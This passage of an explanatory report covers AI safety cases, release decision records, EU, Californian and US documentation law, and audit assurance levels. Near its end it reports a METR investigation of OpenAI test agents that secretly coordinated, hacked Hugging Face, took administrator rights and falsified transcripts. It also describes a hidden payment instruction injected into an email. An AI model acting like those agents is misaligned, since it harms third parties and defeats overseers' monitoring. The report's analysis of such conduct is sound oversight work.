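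Barrett and colleagues' experience also suggests a quicker form of review. Their combined notes from a first independent reading already contained many of the problems they later developed in detail. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents. For the shop, a one-page claim tree and an afternoon with two sceptical readers would probably find most of the serious gaps. A developer whose system could cause irreversible harm needs the longer review too, because a first reading could miss gaps that matter.

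### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Some risk remains after every repair, and someone, whom safety engineers call the risk owner, has to decide whether to accept it. British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the owner keeps reducing it until the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

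When only its own money is at risk, the shop can compare costs. If staff spent five minutes checking each of the 200 refunds a day, they would need nearly 17 hours, which would cost about 420 euros at 25 euros an hour. If the four wrongful refunds averaged 60 euros, the checks would save at most 240 euros, so the shop could reasonably skip them. ALARP is a better rule for customers' addresses, because the shop would save money by skipping a control but customers would suffer from a leak. Under ALARP, the shop may have to add a control even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

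ALARP works less well for the largest risks. If the harm from a catastrophe were infinite, no precaution could be disproportionate, and the rule would forbid any release with the slightest chance of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues nevertheless suggest ALARP as a way to handle existential catastrophes, whose severity, they note, would appear to be infinite. A developer needs a stated limit on the acceptable probability of catastrophe, and it is hard to see why the developer alone should set it. Google DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues answer that until society agrees, the developer must at least state what scale of harm its case covers.

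They also recommend naming the organisation, not individual employees, as the author of a safety case, so that reviewers can criticise it without attacking a colleague. There can still be a named risk owner, because the organisation can endorse the argument while one person signs the decision to rely on it.

That signature belongs in a release decision record, a short document that the shop adds to the evidence package.

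| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release configuration d83b… to all customers for three months |
| Basis | Claim tree, version 3, with the hash of the release manifest |
| Weakest claim | Claim 4, because the 300 attacks covered only 15 scenarios |
| Wrongful refunds | Up to 800 euros a day; accepted by the head of operations |
| Hijacked customer mailboxes | Possible leak of an address; accepted by the head of security |
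| Leak at the model provider | The shop can't test this; accepted by the managing director |
| Objection | The test lead wanted two more weeks of attacks |
| Answer to the objection | Staff will review a sample of refunds every day for the first two weeks |
| Reasons to reopen | Any lapse condition, or a finding that contradicts an assumption |

Neither department head had accepted the risk of a leak from the provider in the threat model, so it went to their superior. Customers would bear much of the harm but did not sign the record, so the shop should at least tell them that another company processes their emails.

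An objection is worth keeping in the record even if the developer overruled it. If OpenAI had needed to give a written answer to the testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, somebody there would have had to explain why good ratings mattered more than the testers' concerns. Some regulators also ask for the reasons for proceeding, and the record can supply them.

The shop should write the record before the launch and never edit it afterwards. When the delivery-note attack turns up a month later, the managers may misremember having always had doubts about the order form. The original record will show that they assumed attacks could come only through the inbox, and the head of operations will have to sign a new decision.

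## What does the law require at release?

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a release decision record for the refund agent. The heads of operations and security signed one because they thought it wise. The Act's heaviest documentation duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Refunds for online orders aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although the agent would probably count as high-risk under Syed and colleagues' framework. The shop must tell customers they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and data-protection law still covers customers' emails.

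The model provider has more obligations, which can help the shop. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems on them, including the type and origin of the training data where applicable. The shop could use it to replace some of the "unknown" entries in its bill of materials, although a general description won't identify individual datasets.

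### Three legal texts and five artefacts

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the Model Report that developers who sign the EU's code commit to writing for their most capable models. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces California's frontier-model law, SB 53. None of these texts requires the whole five-part package.

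| Artefact | Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Model Report (most capable models) | SB 53 (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Software versions, third-party models and tools, origins of datasets; no full component list | Model versions, training method and data; no component list | None |
| Threat model | Risk management system, foreseeable sources of harm, cybersecurity measures | Risk scenarios, risk modelling and estimates | Large developers only: summary of catastrophic-risk assessments |
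| Red-team report | Dated and signed test reports; no specific mention of attacks | Methods, results and at least five random samples for each relevant evaluation | Large developers only: summary of results and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Cards | Purpose, limits, accuracy for specific groups, instructions for use | Capabilities, expected use, intended behaviour, system prompt | Intended uses, restrictions, languages, types of output |
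| Rollback plan | None | None, though signatories must withdraw or recall a model if necessary | None, though large developers must describe how they respond to incidents |

The clearest gap in the AI Act is that it does not require a rollback plan. It requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, and Annex IV calls for an account of the oversight measures. But stopping the system is only one part of a rollback plan, which must also cover how to restore a working configuration and repair the harm.

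### High-risk systems in the EU

If the shop adapted its agent to rank job applications, the new system would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to complete the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date.

Annex IV divides this documentation into nine points. It begins with the system's purpose, version and relation to earlier versions. The longest point covers development, including third-party models, design choices and the reasons for them, datasets, human oversight, testing and cybersecurity. The provider must also describe accuracy for specific groups of people, so an overall score that hid poor results for Polish applicants wouldn't be enough. Other points cover risk management, changes over the system's life and monitoring after release.

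Annex IV requires test reports to be dated and signed by the people responsible, which would help an investigator establish who knew about a fault. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, so the provider needs some evidence that they do. But Annex IV doesn't prescribe a number of attack attempts or an attacker's budget, so an official who checked only that a signed report existed might not notice whether it covered 20 weak attacks or 2,000 good ones.

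These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028.

A listed system on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the shop launched its ranking system on 1 December 2027 and made only small changes, it could run the system for years without an Annex IV file. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid larger improvements.

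Orrick attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of producing technical standards. This is a reasonable justification, because without standards a provider can't be sure what will count as compliance. The amendment also extends some relief for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million euros. These companies may use a simplified form for their documentation, and the bodies that assess compliance must accept it.

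### What goes into a Model Report

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", and so falls under the code, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. All providers of general-purpose models must prepare some technical documentation, but the requirements are much less demanding than those for the Model Report. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the start of the list of what this documentation must contain.

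The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification, and explain how it decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators. This is close to a safety case that states when it would lapse. The refund agent's claim tree and release decision record would contain most of this information, though for a much smaller risk.

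The code also addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that readers can't tell what test result would have crossed a threshold. For the main risks, developers must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. But the developer chooses the tiers, so it could still set the next one far above the model's current abilities. It must defend that choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

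**Evaluation methods.** For each evaluation that bears on systemic risk, the report covers the tasks, the scoring, the results and what the testers did to bring out the model's full ability. Where possible, it compares the scores with human performance. It also describes the testers' access, time and other resources, much as an audit card would.

The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection matters because a developer choosing the samples would be tempted to pick flattering ones. Five samples can also expose a basic mistake. For example, a few full transcripts might have shown that the runs Gray Swan labelled "without thinking" did contain thinking.

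Five samples are a poor way to find rare failures. If a fault affects 20% of outputs, the chance that at least one of the five contains it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it affects 1%, the chance is only about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need several hundred for a good chance of seeing the rarer fault.

**External reports.** The developer attaches any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It must also explain its choice of evaluator or, if no independent evaluator took part, why the code allowed this. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, and attaching a report doesn't mean that the developer endorses it.

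**Updates.** A developer must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for release has become materially weaker. The code gives several examples:

- One of the lapse conditions has occurred.
- Further training, new tools or more computing power at run time have changed what the model can do.
- Customers are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
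- Better test methods have cast doubt on the earlier results.

Because the rule refers to similar models, one company's incident can require another company to reassess its own models. Anthropic's reassessment after the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of response the rule calls for. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

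The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The public could then be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the detailed test results. The code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the report before the release.

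The code also requires documentation of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of how it fits into larger systems. The developer must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and provide it on request. By the time of a request, the developer may have withdrawn the model and most of the people who tested it may have left, so the records need to be understandable without their help.

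### A voluntary code with binding law behind it

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every provider of these models. Signing offers a recognised way to show compliance, although Samwald and colleagues state that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of it. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risks.

The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million.

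Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence that starts with requests for information, including model reports. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. For the next step, an EU implementing regulation on EUR-Lex refers to the Commission's powers to appoint independent experts and to request access to a model through its API or source code.

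So far the AI Office has preferred technical discussions with providers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" and says will continue, perhaps more intensively. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open as early as December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

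### California's two levels of disclosure

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

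Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report has to include:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the computing threshold and comply without publishing any test results, so readers would learn almost nothing about safety from its required disclosures.

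Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Both kinds of developer can put the information in a system card or model card, so companies that already publish detailed cards have little to add.

Large developers must also publish the framework itself, which describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law also requires them to comply with their framework, which makes its promises legal duties, but a vague framework is hard to breach.

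The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. California can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For the largest companies, that is far below the EU's maximum, so the risk of public embarrassment may deter them more than the fine.

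New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier models. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Until Congress passes such a law, a developer that operates nationally has to compare the states' definitions and deadlines for each release.

### Voluntary access for the US government

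The federal government asks for access to models rather than a set of documents. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

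Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Conner explains why in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He points out that the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June, ten days after the order, and that OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 until the administration reportedly gave the "green light" for a broad release in July. Conner accepts that no single step creates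 a licensing regime but argues that together they amount to one, because a company that has seen a competitor lose access to its market will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request.

An analyst made the same prediction as Conner when Trump signed the order, and wrote on 26 June that events had proved it correct (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026).

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, although it rests on two cases within a month. A developer can still legally decline to take part. But an ordinary licence has published criteria and usually a way to appeal, whereas by October the government had not released its framework, so a developer couldn't know which evidence would satisfy officials or whether its model was covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing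 a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they face a review.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the example of a government that lets one political party, but not the other, use a new model before an election. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

Others worry that the system is too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It also points out that federal computers holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) considers the order a useful basis for regulation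 but criticises the decision not to make it mandatory.

### Where an SBOM is compulsory

The bill of materials has stronger support in product-safety and cybersecurity law than in AI law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a software bill of materials for software and connected devices. It must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but authorities can ask to see it. The Act's main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

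This minimum is lower than CISA's, and a manufacturer could meet it and still omit a component like XZ Utils. A careful manufacturer would list every component, since a scanner can usually collect the deeper dependencies with little extra work.

In the United States, makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM when they apply for permission to sell the device. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required this since 2023. The SBOM must list commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

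Neither law specifically requires entries for model weights or training data. The maker of a scanner that uses AI to look for tumours would have to list the scanner's image-processing library but could leave out the dataset used to train the model. The G7's voluntary minimum elements cover such items.

The shop uses the refund agent itself and doesn't sell it, so the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require an SBOM for it. If the shop packaged the agent as downloadable software for other shops, it would become a manufacturer and need one.

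### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the documentation duties above begin only when a model or system reaches the market or an outside party. A developer can give a powerful model to thousands of its own staff months before then, and may never sell it.

Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Internal use therefore doesn't require a transparency report. But a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively internally.

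Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. Smaller frontier developers don't have to. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. This protects information that could help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the summaries.

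In the EU, developers who sign the code agree to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, so the commitment covers internal use too. They also agree to describe in the Model Report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but the report is due only when the model goes on the market. If a company used a model to write its training code for a year and then replaced it without releasing it, the AI Office might never receive a report on it.

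The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The exemption makes some sense for a model on an isolated computer, but it is much harder to defend when a model under test can reach other companies' systems, because those companies face the risk whether or not the model is on the market.

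The US order has a similar gap. Its access period comes before release to trusted partners, so if a company plans no such release, there is no date to count back from.

After the agent incidents, Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of US law and policy at the legal research organisation LawAI, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments.

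### Too burdensome or too weak?

The Trump administration has repeatedly described AI regulation as a burden. According to the law firm DWT (2025), an executive order of December 2025 aimed to preempt or penalise burdensome state rules, partly because of the "patchwork" they create. A scholar at ICLE, a law and economics centre, welcomed the June order's voluntary process as a clear improvement on proposals to make frontier AI "a licensed industry" (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*).

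The complaint that the laws form a patchwork is stronger than the complaint about any one document. A large developer that already writes system cards can meet SB 53's reporting duty with a few more pages. But it has to work with several definitions of a frontier model, an incident and a substantial change, each of which needs legal advice, and that work does little for safety. California partly addresses this for incident reporting, where its Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but it has no such option for transparency reports.

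Heavy documentation requirements can also favour the companies with the most lawyers. Both the AI Act and SB 53 require less of smaller firms in order to prevent this, and the code lets those firms put less detail in their Model Reports. But a small company can still build a dangerous model. California's legislature wrote that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

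Those who want stronger duties can also cite the legislature, which found that developers' voluntary reporting wasn't consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public. Yet SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and gives the public only summaries. Its threshold for catastrophe is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted an EU inquiry, but it may well fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, because no one died and the damage was probably far below a billion dollars.

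In the EU, the AI Office receives the unredacted Model Report, while the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. This is a defensible way to handle dangerous details, but it relies on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to read and question the reports. Meeting a filing deadline also doesn't establish that the developer's statements are true.

As a compromise, lawmakers could keep the number of documents small but make their contents more exact. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 partly does this, since it combines transparency duties with independent audits and security tests, according to Tech Policy Press. Lawmakers could also require a tested rollback plan, which none of the three texts in the table requires. Developers would only need to attach the record of their last drill, though those without a tested plan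 would first have to find out how long it takes to withdraw their model.

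## What can an auditor conclude from the package?

Someone independent has to compare an evidence package with the system to find out whether the package is true. This takes four separate checks, and passing one is little evidence of passing the next. The refund agent's 200-euro limit is a simple example (the shop's figures are again illustrative).

| Check | How the limit could pass | What would still be open |
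|---|---|---|
| The document exists | The threat model lists a 200-euro limit | Whether the real limit is 200 euros |
| The document is accurate | The live refund tool's code sets the limit at 200 euros | Whether the code does what its author intended |
| The control works | The tool rejects a test request for 201 euros | Whether many smaller refunds add up to a serious loss |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The head of operations has accepted wrongful refunds of up to 800 euros a day | Whether the people who would bear the harm agree |

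An auditor can check directly whether a document exists, whether it is accurate and whether a control works. The risk owner or the law determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor can only check that the right person made that decision, using correct figures and limits set in advance.

### Following one threat through the refund agent's package

Suppose an auditor visits the shop two weeks after the launch of configuration d83b…, before anyone has noticed that delivery notes reach the model. The auditor has three days, which isn't enough to check everything, so they pick a few threats at random and follow each one to the end. One of these threats is the email containing a hidden instruction to pay.

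The threat model cites the retest, in which 300 attacks produced no payouts. The auditor uses a short script to compare all 300 results with the payment company's own log. Checking only a sample would be weaker, because if the testers had recorded ten payouts as failed attacks, a random sample of 30 results would miss all ten about a third of the time.

Next, the auditor repeats 60 of the attacks, four from each of the 15 scenarios, and again gets no payouts. This supports the testers' account of what they did, but the auditor should also write some new attacks.

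The auditor then computes the hashes on the live server instead of accepting a printout. Seven of the eight parts match the release manifest. For the eighth, the hosted model, the auditor has to rely on the provider's promise not to change it.

The record of the last rollback drill shows that staff restored the earlier configuration in 26 minutes. That configuration was 7c1e…, the one with the six payouts. The record is accurate and the procedure works, but the procedure restores an unsafe version. Until the shop has a second safe version, the plan should end with staff handling refunds, which nobody has rehearsed.

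The head of operations accepted losses of up to 800 euros a day because the shop expected four wrongful refunds a day. The auditor checks one day's 200 refunds against the courier's records and finds nine that were wrongful. If the average were four, only about 2% of days would have nine or more, so the estimate is probably too low. Nine wrongful refunds could cost up to 1,800 euros, which is above the shop's limit of 1,000. The real loss may be smaller, since many refunds are for less than 200 euros, but the head of operations needs to decide again with a better estimate.

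The checks so far start from the documents, so they can only expose faults in what the shop wrote down. The auditor could also take a sample of 50 messages that the server sent to the model and trace where each piece of text came from. If one order in 20 has a delivery note, the sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one, and the threat model has no entry point for delivery notes. An hour of this work would probably reveal this gap, which the shop's own tester took a month to find.

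### How much confidence an audit can give

Even a careful auditor takes some of the company's statements on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much. The levels apply to frontier developers and depend partly on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor sends requests and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and white-box access lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings.

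| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box; samples of training logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
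| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that staff followed the release gate. A company could probably still deceive its auditor at either level.

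*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026 and its cost figures as very uncertain. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in demand for audits. The scale is still useful because the word "audited" alone could describe either three weeks of testing or three years of inspection.

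Higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit of one well-controlled product can be correct and still mislead, because the company may also run an internal research model with wider permissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "portfolio blindness".

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a narrower scale, which describes only what outside testers of a model receive:

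- **AL1** gives black-box access, including to versions without safety training. Testers can read the model's reasoning and switch off its filters, and they learn in outline what the training data covered and what the company's own tests found.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access. Testers can train the model further on their own data and see word probabilities, and the company describes its testing methods in detail.
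- **AL3** adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

Testers get at least 20 business days at access levels AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, with AL1 as the minimum. They think frontier companies can clearly provide AL2, but they knew of no outside testers who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

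They also argue that one kind of access can't simply replace another. Testers who had the entire training dataset but only black-box access to the model would still struggle to find a back door in it. Extra documents are also less useful if auditors don't have time to read them.

AL3 access isn't enough for an AAL-3 audit, despite the similar names. A tester with AL3 access could know almost everything about one model but nothing about the others the company runs.

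### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. To be certified, an organisation must assess its AI risks and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, choose controls or justify leaving them out, audit itself and correct its faults. An outside certification body reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates usually last three years, with a check every year.

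The certificate applies to the organisation's procedures rather than to a model or a release. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, and the certification body doesn't have to attack the refund agent, so the shop could hold a valid certificate when a fraudster hides an instruction in a delivery note. The certificate would be some evidence that the shop has a procedure for recording the incident and preventing another. A buyer should check the certificate's scope, which may be only one department, and still ask for the evidence on the version they are buying.

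### Scoring the promises in safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and a firm promise scored higher than wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

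Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The totals are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately held a young industry to the demanding standards of much older ones. The gap between the two columns is harder to excuse, because at least one company had already made each of the stronger promises.

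Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits. Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that staff followed the procedure without judging whether it reduced the risk. None of them promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

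These scores measure whether a promise exists, which is the easiest of the four checks. A company could earn credit for a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Companies also revise their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version used in the study.

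### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outsiders can learn much more from raw records. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

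Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The shop's auditor took the same approach by starting from the live messages instead of the threat model.

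The records themselves were open to doubt. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI also copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR considered it unlikely that the agents had altered the board but couldn't rule it out. The refund agent can't write to the payment company's log, so that log is better evidence than anything on the shop's own server.

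The text was far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view. METR acknowledges that it might not have detected deliberate deception by its own AI assistants.

An evidence package prepared only for public releases would have missed most of the danger. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend for production, so no release would have required a system card or red-team report for it. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test, so the public package would have described a different configuration. That package would probably also have left out the shared software store through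 which the agents found each other, because customers don't use it.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's planned fixes. The investigation therefore established a lot about what happened, but not whether OpenAI's controls now work or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and examine the planned fixes. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

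### Independence, payment, confidentiality and time

METR writes that it took care not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing its report. It stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. The reader suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents if companies won't grant it voluntarily. Such a law would remove the need to please the company, but the state would have to pay for investigators with rare skills.

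For ordinary audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Such strict rules would exclude many of the best-qualified people, since only a few hundred work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI. As a compromise, recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. The researchers who scored the safety frameworks disclosed a conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

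An auditor who is paid by the developer and hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Auditors in other fields often limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. To meet those limits, an auditor would need at least ten or seven clients of equal size, respectively. That is difficult with so few frontier developers, unless the auditor also works for smaller companies. Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead. Each of these would shift the cost to someone else, and there is little evidence yet on how well they work, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends studying the options rather than adopting a particular one.

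Refusing fees doesn't remove the dependence entirely. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. If the company had been less helpful, the investigators would have done much less in the same six days.

**Confidentiality.** Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, use monitored laptops and sign non-disclosure agreements, though the company then has to spend staff time on supervision. The board and sometimes a regulator can read the full report while the public gets a summary, but the public then has to trust the auditor's judgement about what to leave out. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from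 METR's report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* advises the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

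**Time.** Under the EU's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside tests, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week in 2025. Twenty days would give the same staff four times as many working hours, enough to repeat failed tests and design new ones. However, the developer might have to delay its launch and would have to support the testers for longer. The model may also change during those four weeks. Testers could do most of their work on an early version and repeat a short set of tests on the final one, but those tests could miss a problem introduced by a late change.

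### Who will verify developers' claims in California?

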